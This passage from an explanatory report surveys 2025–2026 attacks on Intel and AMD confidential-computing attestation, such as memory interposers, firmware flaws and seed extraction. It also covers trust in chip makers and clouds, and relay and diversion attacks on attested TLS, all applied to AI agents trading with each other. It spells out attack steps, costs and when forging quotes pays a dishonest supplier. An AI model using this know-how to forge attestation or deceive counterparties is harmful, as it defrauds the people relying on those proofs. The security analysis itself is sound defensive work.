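The GPU checks failed as well. NVIDIA's attestation report doesn't identify the virtual machine that the GPU serves, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). The researchers could present a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own, so they could run a chat application's model with no protection. A buyer that demanded separate proofs for the virtual machine and the GPU would have accepted both proofs.

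On AMD they extracted an application's signing key from a protected virtual machine, rather than the attestation key, even though the chip hides ciphertexts from the hypervisor. For a scheme based on key encumbrance, this may be just as damaging. The supplier could show an accurate quote, steal the payment key from the enclave, and sign whatever it liked.

### Battering RAM

Battering RAM, published at about the same time by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer costing about $50 to alter the memory's behaviour. It builds on an earlier attack, BadRAM, which made a memory module report twice its real size, so that two addresses led to the same place and the host could reach protected data through the second. Intel and AMD responded by adding checks at startup. The new interposer behaves normally during those checks. It then redirects protected addresses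 to places the attacker controls "with just a flip of a switch", according to the researchers' website, as quoted by The Hacker News.

On SGX servers with DDR4 memory, the Battering RAM attack could read and write protected memory and extract the attestation secrets. The paper also reports a complete bypass of SEV-SNP attestation on AMD. Battering RAM mainly broke the integrity of memory, the assurance that nobody has altered or moved the data, whereas WireTap mainly broke its confidentiality.

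Intel recommends a mode called cryptographic integrity as additional protection against attacks like this one, which use duplicate addresses. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. Intel doesn't claim that it helps against a listener such as WireTap.

### Software attacks on AMD chips

The supplier may rent its server from a cloud company and have no access to the memory slots. A software attack is also more convenient for the cloud company's staff, who run the hypervisor and firmware remotely. SEV-SNP is designed to stop these staff, but two 2026 papers describe attacks they could use to forge AMD reports.

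*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, attacks the network inside an AMD chip that carries data between the processor cores, the memory and other devices. The motherboard's firmware sets some of the routing rules. AMD doesn't trust that firmware, so it locks the rules for memory. But firmware could still change the rules for devices, and the researchers found that the network applies those before the memory rules. Malicious firmware can therefore redirect the security processor's writes from memory to a device.

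SEV-SNP relies on a table that records who owns each page of memory, which the security processor fills in as the machine starts. If those writes don't reach their destination, the table no longer keeps the hypervisor out. The researchers could then read and write a victim's memory, turn on debug mode while the victim was running, and forge reports. They told AMD in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged the flaw and planned to list it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Shen and Qin include Fabricked in a group of attacks for which AMD has issued firmware and microcode updates with higher version numbers, so a buyer can exclude it by requiring a recent version. Schlüter and colleagues found Intel's equivalent checks too poorly documented to analyse, so their paper doesn't show whether Intel has a similar flaw.

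Shen and Qin's own attack affects Milan, the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP, and it defeats the version check itself. Each chip holds a secret root seed. Let $s_{255}$ be that seed, and let

$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i),$$

where $H$ is a one-way hash function. Firmware with version number $v$ receives a key derived from $s_v$. (The real design repeats this for three layers of software.) Anyone who has $s_v$ can compute the values for older versions by hashing, but can't go back up the chain to newer ones. If version 3 has a flaw and version 4 repairs it, a host can reinstall version 3 and take its key, but that key can't sign a report that claims version 4.

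The scheme fails if old firmware can reach the seed at the top. Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw in how Milan decrypts its firmware. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 without technical details. The flaw is in code that AMD can't change after manufacture, so AMD had raised the version number instead, and the exploit alone gave the researchers only the oldest keys. They then found that the chip prevents reading the seed but not writing to it. The seed is stored in fuses, tiny components that the chip can permanently alter but not restore, and the researchers found two independent ways to learn its value by writing to them.

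With the seed, they could sign reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not released. Requiring recent firmware does not protect the buyer, because the forger can claim any version. The whole chain runs in software, and the code is public.

AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. This is a weak answer, since versioned keys were meant to keep a flaw in old firmware from affecting reports about new firmware. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan chips, and AMD's newer chips also check the firmware after decryption, which blocks the attack's first step. A buyer could refuse Milan chips, but that would exclude honest firms that still use them.

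### DDRop

Battering RAM's method of redirecting addresses does not work on DDR5, whose memory commands have a different format. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that instead drops selected writes. It corrupts a write command so that the memory module discards it, and suppresses the error signal that would have alerted the processor. The parts cost $159 when bought for ten systems, excluding labour and research, and the board takes minutes to install. It runs at the memory's full speed, whereas the earlier listening devices had to slow the memory, which made them easier to notice.

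The property that fails is *freshness*, the assurance that memory holds the latest value written to it. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If someone prevents a new line from being written, the old line remains and still makes sense. SEV-SNP's ownership checks can stop a hypervisor from putting back an old page, but they can't detect a write that never arrived.

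On TDX, the researchers dropped the writes that Intel's trusted firmware uses to clear a new table of memory addresses. The table kept contents they had planted earlier, which let their virtual machine access any address in memory, including the record of its launch measurement. They replaced that measurement with a legitimate program's, and the TDX firmware then returned a valid report containing the false value, without any key leaving the chip. The forgery works even in Intel's stronger integrity mode, because the attacker's virtual machine alters data encrypted under its own key.

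In TDX's default mode, the DDRop researchers could also switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory and then restore the original settings, all without changing the victim's attestation status. Each attempt to switch modes had a 50% chance of success. DDRop also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD, but the researchers demonstrated the forged measurement only on Intel. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports their claim that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading data from it.

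The following table sets the six attacks side by side. The costs exclude the server and the attacker's time.

| Attack | What failed | Access needed | Cost | Result | Chip maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Confidentiality of memory, through deterministic encryption | Physical, plus control of the host's software | Up to $1,000 | Attestation key from Intel SGX on DDR4 servers | Intel: out of scope |
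| TEE.fail (2025) | The same, on DDR5 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel key that certifies attestation keys; an application's key on AMD | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Integrity of memory on DDR4 | Physical, plus control of the host's software | About $50 | Attestation secrets from SGX; attestation bypass on AMD | Intel: out of scope, but a stronger mode helps on newer chips |
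| Fabricked (2026) | Protection of AMD's start-up from the motherboard's firmware | Software only | No parts | Forged AMD reports | AMD acknowledged it and issued updates |
| Milan root seed (2026) | Write protection of the chip's secret seed | Software only | No parts | Valid AMD keys for every firmware version | AMD: no action necessary |
| DDRop (2026) | Freshness of memory | One brief visit, then software | $159 | Genuine Intel signature on a false measurement | Intel and AMD had advance notice |

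### When forgery pays

Suppose that the supplier gains an extra $20 on each deal by reading the buyer's budget and raising its price. If the attack costs $1,000, it pays for itself after 50 deals. In general, a forger with cost $C$ and gain $g$ per deal breaks even after

$$n = \frac{C}{g}$$

deals. With DDRop's $159 in parts, that is 8 deals. A forger that also had to buy a server for $5,000 would need about 300 deals at the $1,000 attack. An agent that closes one deal a minute would get through 300 in five hours, so a buyer can't assume that small deals are too small to be worth forging for.

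The key is reusable until somebody revokes it. Let $p$ be the probability that any one dishonest deal leads to revocation. The forger then gets $1/p$ deals on average before it has to stop, and forgery pays if $g/p > C$, or

$$p < \frac{g}{C}.$$

If a dishonest deal gains the supplier $20 and the attack costs $1,000, the supplier profits unless the probability $p$ that a dishonest deal exposes the key is at least 2%. For a $159 attack, the limit is about 13%. A supplier that used the budget figure only to ask for a slightly higher price would leave almost no trace, so $p$ is probably far below either limit.

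A deposit makes forgery less profitable if the forger loses it when its key is exposed, though this still depends on somebody noticing. With a deposit of $B$, forgery pays only if $p < g/(C+B)$, so a deposit of $9,000 would lower the limit from 2% to 0.2%.

Replacing a revoked key also costs less than getting the first one, because the forger keeps its equipment and needs only another processor. It could buy one second-hand, extract its key and resell it. The probability $q$ that a passing quote is false therefore depends on the value and number of deals as much as on the hardware. It will be higher in a market with many rapid trades and no deposits, and the cooperative protocol can tolerate it only up to a limit.

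### What revocation can and cannot repair

Revocation works well against a key known to have leaked. The TEE.fail researchers ran a bot that created fake quotes with a genuine Intel key. Intel added the key to its revocation lists and told verifiers to use a copy more recent than 9 November 2025, which should make the bot's quotes fail. Intel also warned that the sample checking tool supplied with the bot uses an old stored copy of the list and still accepts the fakes. An agent that stores the list for a month to save time can likewise accept quotes signed with a revoked key until it fetches a new copy.

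If a thief keeps an extracted key private, nobody has a reason to put the key on a revocation list. Anyone who suspects misuse can report it to Intel, but a victim sees only a valid attestation quote and a worse price than expected.

The key may also have been stolen long before the sale. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, Elod, who was evaluating TDX for his organisation, asked Intel what a machine's owner should do, since an attacker could have taken the key months or years before installation, for example from a second-hand processor. Locking the server in a cage doesn't help if someone already has a copy of its key. An honest supplier could unknowingly buy such a processor, and revocation would then cut off its agent along with the thief's.

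Version updates repair flaws in software, so after Fabricked a buyer can insist on patched firmware. Updates don't help against an interposer that exploits the memory encryption, because the forger can update its machine and steal the new key too. They also don't help on Milan chips once the seed has been extracted, because the seed yields the keys for all future versions. Only refusing that particular chip would help, provided that somebody knows which chip it is.

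DDRop makes revocation harder because there is no stolen key to put on a revocation list. The forged quotes come from a genuine processor that may also produce accurate ones. If somebody finds the interposer, the processor's manufacturer could revoke that processor, but the forger can move the interposer to another.

Revocation cannot recover what a buyer has already disclosed. If a supplier sends a false attestation quote on Monday and the key that signed it is added to the revocation list on Friday, the supplier still knows the buyer's budget. Revocation also cannot undo a leak of Secret Network's shared secret, which unlocks data that other people have stored. Networks and firms that hold long-lived secrets therefore need a way to replace them as well as exclude the forger.

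### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD respond that they never promised their products would withstand these physical attacks. Intel cites its 2021 paper on server SGX, which says the memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against someone with physical access. Intel therefore did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and it kept that position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on attacks that make two addresses map to the same memory location.

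Researchers who build on these chips often adopt the same limits. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting properties of large generative models, considers an attacker who tries to learn the signing key and forge quotes, but excludes attacks on the memory bus. Its guarantees would hold in a guarded data centre but not on a supplier's own server.

Chuang and colleagues reply that excluding physical attacks doesn't match how people use the technology. Many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, and some blockchain networks admit any machine with a valid quote, wherever it is located. Moore, a security specialist quoted in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, objects to calling physical access out of scope "when it's the entire point". The article also reports that more than a dozen organisations have given confusing, misleading or false public assurances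 about the technology.

De Meulemeester and colleagues add that a cloud data centre doesn't remove the risk. A technician with access to the racks or someone who handles the hardware in transit could install an interposer, and a government could compel access. But bribing a technician is much more expensive and risky than a supplier opening its own server, so $C$ in the break-even formula could be tens of thousands of dollars instead of $159.

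The chip makers did document the limit, and Rezabek and colleagues point out that the encryption still stops simpler physical attacks, such as removing the memory modules and reading them elsewhere. But the limit matters most when the counterpart's operator is also the host, which is the case agents are likely to meet. A quote from the supplier's own premises shows little more than that the supplier didn't think forging it was worth the money.

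This defence doesn't cover the software attacks. Fabricked and the Milan attack assume that the hypervisor and motherboard firmware are untrusted, which is the situation SEV-SNP is meant to handle. AMD treated Fabricked as a flaw and fixed it, but declined to act on the Milan attack, even though it lets a host forge reports without physical access to the machine.

The WireTap paper recommends that networks stop admitting arbitrary machines and require further permission before trusting one. According to SecurityWeek, it also proposes technical remedies, including more randomness in each encrypted block, faster memory, and encryption of the signature inside the quote, which would hide the value an eavesdropper needs to calculate the key. These would make the WireTap attack harder but would not restore freshness, so DDRop would still be possible. Since the buyer can't repair the supplier's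 chip, the buyer's practical choices are to limit what it discloses, demand a deposit, or ask for a custody endorsement from someone the supplier doesn't control.

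## Trust in chip makers and data centres

The buyer has to trust whichever organisation signs the custody endorsement, such as a cloud company. The buyer also has to trust the chip maker, even if every signature is valid and nobody has ever opened the supplier's server.

### What the chip maker controls

Rezabek and colleagues explain that on a TDX server, one Intel enclave creates the attestation key and another certifies it with a second key, for which Intel issues the certificate. The buyer has no independent way to check that a certified key belongs to a real processor. Intel could create a key on an ordinary computer, certify it, and sign a quote with any measurement. Nothing suggests that it has, and discovery would badly damage its business, but the buyer has to trust Intel not to, because the cryptography cannot rule it out. AMD could do the same with its own root key.

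Intel also influences which honest machines pass attestation. When a server with several processors registers, Intel checks that it is genuine and unrevoked. Verifiers then get certificates, revocation lists, version information and the expected identities of Intel's enclaves from Intel's online services. Intel decides when to begin a round of updates, after which an honest supplier that hasn't installed them may fail the buyer's check.

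These updates are necessary because the chip maker's own software has flaws. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) published a high-severity advisory for the TDX module, the software that isolates protected virtual machines, and released new firmware. The buyer therefore has to keep accepting new code from Intel. One safeguard is that a TDX quote includes the module's measurement. If Intel gave a single customer a weakened module, that customer's measurement would differ from everyone else's, and a verifier that compared them could notice.

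The chip maker can also end the product, as Intel is doing with SGX. An undated Intel support article said the company had no plans to drop SGX from its Xeon server chips, but Intel announced the phase-out in October 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel attributed the decision to customers' preference for protecting whole virtual machines and did not mention security. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets the decision as an implicit admission, after nine years, that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies.

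Once Intel's support ends, a newly discovered flaw would presumably go unpatched, and a careful verifier would have to refuse SGX quotes. Firms have several years to move programs written for SGX, but an agent that can never release its keys will lose them with the hardware unless its code already lets it pass them to a successor on another kind of chip.

### What a government could compel

Chip makers and cloud companies have to obey the law where they operate, so a government may be able to use the companies' powers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the example of the US national security letter, a demand for records with a gag order that stops the company from telling its customer. The US government issued over 11,000 in 2023. But a signing key or a modified hypervisor is much more than a record, so a government would probably need some other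 legal power to get one. The post doesn't name such a power or cite a case of a government doing this.

The key material that chip makers could hand over is partly documented. According to *TEE Anchor*, AMD offers cloud companies an alternative attestation key, called a VLEK, which comes from a seed that AMD manages for each company. *TEE Anchor* also states more generally that a TEE's vendor knows either the attestation key or the secret it comes from. When a server with several processors registers, Intel's service stores the server's provisioning root keys and later uses them to derive the public keys that Intel certifies.

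Intel could probably reconstruct the private keys of registered servers, but this is an inference from the fact that computing a public key normally requires the private one. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* claims that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of every chip and that a legal order could force them to disclose a particular chip's signing key, but it labels this claim as speculative. Whether chip makers can recover existing keys may not matter much, because a trust root can certify a new key and use it to make a false quote.

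The post argues that a government would need help from both the chip maker and the cloud company. The chip maker's key would let the government forge a quote, but it would still have to get between the buyer and the enclave, which the cloud company could arrange. When two agents trade, the supplier already controls its own end of the connection, so a government working with the supplier would need only the chip maker's help.

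### A data centre and a basement

Guards and biometric locks make most of the physical attacks on memory described earlier far harder, but an ordinary quote doesn't show whether a server has that protection. Google publishes the firmware that its protected virtual machines start with, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that anyone can download it and run it on a TDX server at home. The home server's quote has a valid Intel signature and the same firmware measurement as a quote from Google's data centre, so only the identifier of the individual processor would distinguish the two.

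A cloud company's certificate doesn't by itself prove that the quote sent with it came from that company's machines. The supplier could rent a server from the cloud company, get a genuine certificate from it, and send that certificate with a quote from a machine in its own basement. Both would pass. Preventing this *proxy attack* requires linking the certificate to the particular processor that produced the quote.

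### What AWS, Azure and Google sign

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares the three largest cloud companies as they stood before mid-2026. Its author works at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs, and writes as someone who wants more open networks.

| Service | Who signs | Evidence that the provider holds the machine | What the buyer can't verify |
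|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Amazon | Yes, since only Amazon can issue the quote | Amazon's hypervisor; there is no memory encryption against an insider |
| Azure virtual machines on TDX or SEV-SNP | Intel or AMD, plus Microsoft | Yes, through a separate chain of Microsoft certificates | That Microsoft's layer inside the machine matches its published source |
| Google virtual machines on TDX or SEV-SNP | Intel or AMD | None | What the firmware does, since Google publishes the binary but not the source |
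| Google Confidential Space | Google | Yes, through a token that Google signs | Google's own verifier; the service runs only containers (packaged applications) |

Nitro is the easiest to check because it provides a single signed document, but Amazon hosts the machine, makes the chip and signs the document. Azure runs a *paravisor*, a layer of Microsoft's software, beneath the customer's operating system in each protected machine. On TDX, the launch measurement covers the paravisor. The measurements of the customer's software come from a virtual security chip that the paravisor manages, so a buyer checking a supplier's program on Azure depends on Microsoft to report it correctly.

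Google adds the least to Intel's standard quote, so the buyer has less Google software to trust but no evidence of the machine's location. Google signs the expected measurements of its firmware, but not the hardware description tables that the host supplies at startup. These tables can contain small programs that the guest's operating system runs with access to all the guest's memory, including the encrypted part. Researchers showed how a host could use the tables to break into the guest in an attack called BadAML, which Edgeless Systems reproduced on an AMD server. A statement that Google holds the machine wouldn't remove this risk, because Google is the host.

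Google was reportedly working on a way to tie TDX quotes to its own machines, possibly by the end of the second quarter of 2026, so the comparison may already be out of date on this point. A buyer should check a provider's current documents before relying on that provider.

Physical security also doesn't prevent attacks by the host's software. In April 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google claimed that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from protected machines by watching shared parts of the processor, such as its caches. Intel responded in its *TDXRay* (2026) announcement that software inside the enclave can prevent this if it follows Intel's guidance. When reading the supplier's code, the buyer should therefore check whether its memory use depends on the budget figure.

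### Ways to show who holds a machine

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that a particular processor platform belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies its format. Each platform has an identifier, the PIID, in the certificate that accompanies its quotes. A cloud company, a fleet manager or the platform's owner signs a POE containing that identifier and the owner's name, and Intel doesn't sign it. The buyer's verifier accepts the owner's name only if the PIID in the POE is the same as the one in the quote's certificate, so a POE for a rented cloud server wouldn't match a quote from a machine in someone's basement.

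The buyer still has to decide whose signature to trust. The supplier could set up a company that sounds like a data centre operator and have it endorse machines in the supplier's own basement, and the POE would be formally valid. Bronk and colleagues leave the choice of trusted signers to the buyer. They also allow the signer to be someone other than the owner, so a buyer that wants them to be the same has to check this itself.

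A POE can also become out of date. The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. If a cloud company sells a server after two years without resetting it, the new owner could for three more years present an endorsement that names the cloud company. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter validity periods and a factory reset when the server changes hands, which gives it a new identifier and makes the old endorsements useless. The seller has to make sure the reset happens, because a dishonest new owner would want to keep the old identifier.

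The format is still an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires in January 2027 and isn't a standard. *TEE Anchor* describes POE as part of Intel's attestation software. However, the forum moderator Benny_Intel reported in *Platform Ownership Endorsements* that the first release of Intel's generator only extracts the identifiers from quotes and certificates. POE also covers only Intel's chips. AMD's closest equivalent is the VLEK, which shows that a report came from a particular cloud company's machine but isn't open to smaller organisations.

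*TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, uses the same idea for chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. An organisation reads the unique identifier of each processor it holds and signs a certificate containing it. The verifier checks the quote as usual, then compares the identifier in the quote or its certificates with the one in the organisation's certificate. If a server is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke the certificate at once instead of waiting for the chip maker. In the prototype, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX. The Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware existed.

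A stolen attestation key wouldn't normally get a forger past this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. The scheme assumes that nobody can physically reach the organisation's servers. It would still accept a key stolen from a second-hand processor before the organisation bought it, so the designers suggest factory-resetting chips that allow it before deployment.

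Both designs rely on someone's record of which processors are in the building. Rezabek and colleagues propose *data centre execution assurance*, which instead collects evidence from the host computer while the program is running. The cloud company issues a certificate for the security chip in each of its servers. That chip, or a virtual version of it, measures the startup of the host and the virtual machine. The enclave's quote covers some of the same components, so the verifier can check that the two sets of measurements match and that the enclave has recognised the security chip's key. Rezabek and colleagues prove that this resists proxy attacks even if the host's software is malicious, and built it on Google servers with Intel TDX.

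This method is slower. *TEE Anchor* cites about 300 milliseconds for a quote from the virtual security chip and 550 for one from the physical chip. The method also doesn't work on AMD's SEV-SNP, which measures a machine only at launch. According to Rezabek and colleagues, if the link to the security chip fails, the buyer still has ordinary attestation and is no worse off than before.

The Proof of Cloud alliance is separate from Rezabek and colleagues' paper of the same name, though it plans to use their method later. Its members inspect a server, confirm that a known provider controls it, and vote on adding its processor to a shared register. A single firm therefore can't vouch for its own site, but somebody has to visit every machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that only this human inspection was operating, that the planned automated checks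 and continuous monitoring did not exist, and that the public couldn't yet search the register.

The Trustless TEE Initiative wants to make endorsements unnecessary by building chips that resist tampering by their owners. One of its projects is a signing chip that, instead of storing its key, regenerates it from tiny variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. Other projects aim for open designs that outsiders can inspect without breaking the chip. Such chips would make buyers less dependent on Intel and AMD as well as on data centres. But the signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and the full processor still needs a feasibility study, so a buyer who needs an answer in 2026 still needs a person or firm to vouch for the machine.

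### How open networks responded

Several blockchain networks once admitted any server with a valid attestation quote. Their operators don't know one another and may want to cheat, so these networks are the closest real example of a market in which strangers' agents deal with each other. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every network that published a response to the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks either already controlled who could join or began to do so. It doesn't cover networks that published no response.

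Secret Network now lets servers on Azure join without individual approval, accepting Microsoft's signature as the endorsement. Other servers must be on an approved list or be voted in by the network's members. Marlin describes open admission for operators on Amazon's Nitro. BuilderNet, which the TEE.fail researchers attacked in a laboratory, had always chosen its operators.

Automata provides smart contracts that check Intel quotes on 11 blockchains. A quote forged in the TEE.fail research passed this check on a test network. Other projects, including the AI agent framework ElizaOS, rely on Automata's contracts. Some add protections such as lists of approved programs, restrictions on network addresses or deposits that dishonest operators lose. Projects that only check whether the quote is valid remain exposed to forged quotes.

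Admitting more operators helps with some risks and makes others worse. Suppose that ten operators run the same program, and that each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. If they all compute the same result and compare answers, one honest operator is enough to expose a false one, and the chance that all ten are compromised is about one in ten trillion. If all ten also hold the same secret, a single compromised operator can leak it, and the chance of that is

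$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

A network can reduce this risk by splitting the secret so that no single operator holds all of it, but computing on the pieces is slower and needs much more communication. Agents that exchange budgets and trade secrets should therefore want fewer hosts, while agents that only need a correct answer should want more.

### Whether this is only trust in cloud companies

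A reader of the Ethereum forum post asked whether its conclusion was that TEEs don't work and everyone should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that the problem is current hardware in an attacker's hands, which a provider's endorsement addresses, but conceded that the risk from governments remains. The objection has some force, since a buyer who relies on a Nitro quote trusts Amazon alone. With a quote from Intel or AMD, the buyer trusts the chip maker, the cloud company's guards and, because of attacks such as BadAML, part of the cloud company's software.

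The alternative to trusting chip makers and data centres is to trust every counterpart. A manufacturer whose agent buys from 200 suppliers would have to judge 200 firms, each of which could profit from knowing its budget. With attestation and custody endorsements, it might need to judge only two chip makers and three cloud companies. These firms gain little from knowing one manufacturer's budget and have reputations to protect, which is why Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party. Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before leaving in 2025, also thinks that removing the host from the trust boundary is a bad goal. She sees the technology as a way of "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive".

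The argument is weaker when the cloud company has a stake in the deal. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell goods or services of their own. A Nitro quote doesn't protect a buyer against Amazon when the buyer is bargaining with Amazon's sales agent, because Amazon signs the quote. The buyer should ask for a machine that another company holds, or for an Intel or AMD quote from a host the buyer chooses.

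Trusting five firms also concentrates the risk. If one supplier in 200 cheats, the buyer loses on one deal, but if someone obtains a chip maker's root key, every quote from that maker becomes doubtful at once. The buyer usually has no contract with the supplier's cloud company, so it may have nobody to sue if an endorsement is false. Trust in a few large firms is still narrower than trust in every counterpart, and it is easier to check to the extent that those firms publish their code and accept liability for what they sign. Relying on them is probably enough for routine purchases, but a firm about to disclose its main trade secret should want more protection.

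### Agents from rival countries

The argument from reputation depends on a legal system that both firms accept. Suppose the buyer is American and the supplier is Chinese. Tom's Hardware lists Alibaba Cloud and Volcano Cloud among the companies that offer Intel TDX, so the supplier could run its agent in China on an Intel chip. The proof would then depend on both Intel and the host. The buyer would trust Intel but worry that the Chinese authorities could order the host to open the server. The supplier would trust its host but worry that the US authorities could order Intel to help forge a quote.

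Moving the agents to a host in a neutral country helps with custody. The French company OVH has offered servers with TDX since 2024, and a POE or *TEE Anchor* certificate would let OVH endorse those servers. But the chip would still be American, and using one from another country would reassure the supplier but worry the buyer.

The two firms can do better if a correct result matters more than secrecy. Each could run the agreed program on its own side of the border and act only if the results match, so a false answer would require compromising both sides. Secrets are harder to protect this way, because a copy on each side gives both governments a chance to read them. The firms could instead split each secret between enclaves in the two countries and compute on the pieces, so that neither government could read it by seizing the machines within its reach. If both enclaves used American chips,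 the US authorities might still be able to forge quotes for both, but to exploit them they would also have to intercept a connection inside China.

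## Binding the proof to the connection

An attacker who can intercept the buyer's connection may not need to forge anything, because a genuine quote can describe a genuine enclave that isn't at the other end of the connection.

Agents usually connect through Transport Layer Security (TLS), which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and use it to encrypt everything they send each other. The server also presents a certificate and signs the opening messages, called the *handshake*, so the client knows whose server it has reached.

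*Attested TLS* adds a quote to this exchange. In a common version, RA-TLS, the enclave signs its own certificate, which contains the quote and the public key that the quote covers. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) explains that the client can then check the enclave during the same handshake that sets up the encryption, without a separate attestation protocol.

If the enclave prepares the quote before the handshake, an attacker may be able to replay it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how an attacker who compromised one session could have kept its quote and shown it indefinitely from a fake server anywhere. Meta fixed this by including a random number from the client's first message in every quote. A fresh quote can still mislead the buyer in two other ways.

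### Diversion to another machine

In a *diversion* attack, the buyer's connection goes to the wrong enclave, which runs the right program.

1. The buyer's agent opens a connection to the supplier's address.
2. An attacker who controls the routing sends the connection to its own machine, where it has launched the same program in a real enclave.
3. That enclave generates a key and returns a genuine quote that covers the buyer's nonce.
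4. The measurement matches, so the buyer sends its budget. The attacker reads it with a memory attack on its own machine.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports this problem in Intel's RA-TLS and in TLS-a, a proposed internet standard. Both send the quote in place of the server's usual certificate. Usama and Peg (2026) explain that nothing then checks the server's identity, because the measurement doesn't include its hostname.

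Diversion can cause harm even if nobody breaks into an enclave. If two rival suppliers run the same published negotiating program, the buyer could bargain with the wrong one while every check passes.

The remedy is to require an ordinary certificate as well as the quote. This stops an outsider, but not a dishonest supplier, which owns the certificate and chooses the machine. *TEE Anchor* therefore suggests its custody endorsements as a further defence. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a similar approach for the company's own servers, in which an outside company keeps a log of authorised hosts and of the certificates for their AMD chips.

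### Relay of an honest enclave's quote

A *relay* attack uses the quote of the right enclave for a connection that ends somewhere else. It works because the key in the quote only signs the TLS handshake and doesn't encrypt the conversation. In the handshake, the buyer picks a secret number $x$ and the enclave picks a secret number $y$. They send each other the *key shares* $g^x$ and $g^y$, from which both can compute $g^{xy}$ but an eavesdropper can't. The encryption keys come from $g^{xy}$.

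1. The attacker steals the enclave's signing key.
2. The buyer opens a connection and sends $g^x$ and a nonce. The attacker intercepts them and answers with its own key share, $g^a$.
3. The attacker passes the nonce to the real enclave, which returns a fresh quote covering the nonce and its public signing key.
4. The attacker signs its handshake with the stolen key and sends the buyer the signature and the quote.
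5. Every check passes. The buyer encrypts its budget with keys derived from $g^{xa}$, which the attacker can also compute.

The attacker can then send the budget to the real enclave over a second connection and pass back the answer, so the buyer sees the behaviour it expected. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, call this an endpoint-substitution relay. They warn against using one key for both the server's ordinary certificate and the quote, because anyone who steals it can pass both checks.

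### What the formal analysis found

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet of designs that send the quote during the handshake. The ESORICS security conference accepted the study for 2026. The researchers used ProVerif, a tool that takes a formal description of a protocol and works out what an attacker who controls the network could learn or send. ProVerif treats the underlying encryption and signatures as unbreakable, so the attacks it finds come from the protocol's design.

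The researchers started from a version that already prevented diversion and assumed that the attacker could obtain the enclave's signing key. They asked whether the quote was tied to the shared secret $g^{xy}$, to the key that protects the client's handshake messages, and to the key that protects its application data, which would include the buyer's budget.

They tested seven ways of connecting the quote to the session, each of which puts different data in the quote:

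- the random number in the client's first TLS message
- a separate nonce that the client sends for attestation
- the "early exporter", a value that TLS computes at the start of the handshake
- the server's public signing key
- the attestation nonce and the early exporter
- the attestation nonce and the public key
- the attestation nonce, the early exporter and the public key

All seven were insecure. In the kind of handshake they modelled, which doesn't reuse a secret from an earlier session, anyone who sees the client's first message can compute the early exporter, which sounds the most promising of the seven. None of these values depends on the secret that encrypts the buyer's data. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation during the handshake may be unable to protect that data on its own.

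The flaw in Cocos AI, a platform for computing on several parties' private data, is catalogued as CVE-2026-33697 and has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected and notes that extracting the key requires physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. An attacker who can do that could often read the budget directly from the enclave, but the relay is still useful to them because they can steal the key once and then use it from any computer until the enclave replaces it.

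A key is much easier to steal if the enclave uses it for weeks. Meta's enclaves generate a new key pair for each connection request, so a thief would have to extract the key while the client was waiting.

Sardar and colleagues argue that a thief may not need physical access, because an enclave with a poor source of randomness could generate a predictable key. They cite a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which sometimes returned insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, but acknowledge that this doesn't show that any particular attested TLS product was compromised. They also compare the score of 7.5 with TEE.fail's lack of a score, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in the technology. The comparison isn't convincing, since TEE.fail has no score only because the chip makers consider physical attacks out of scope.

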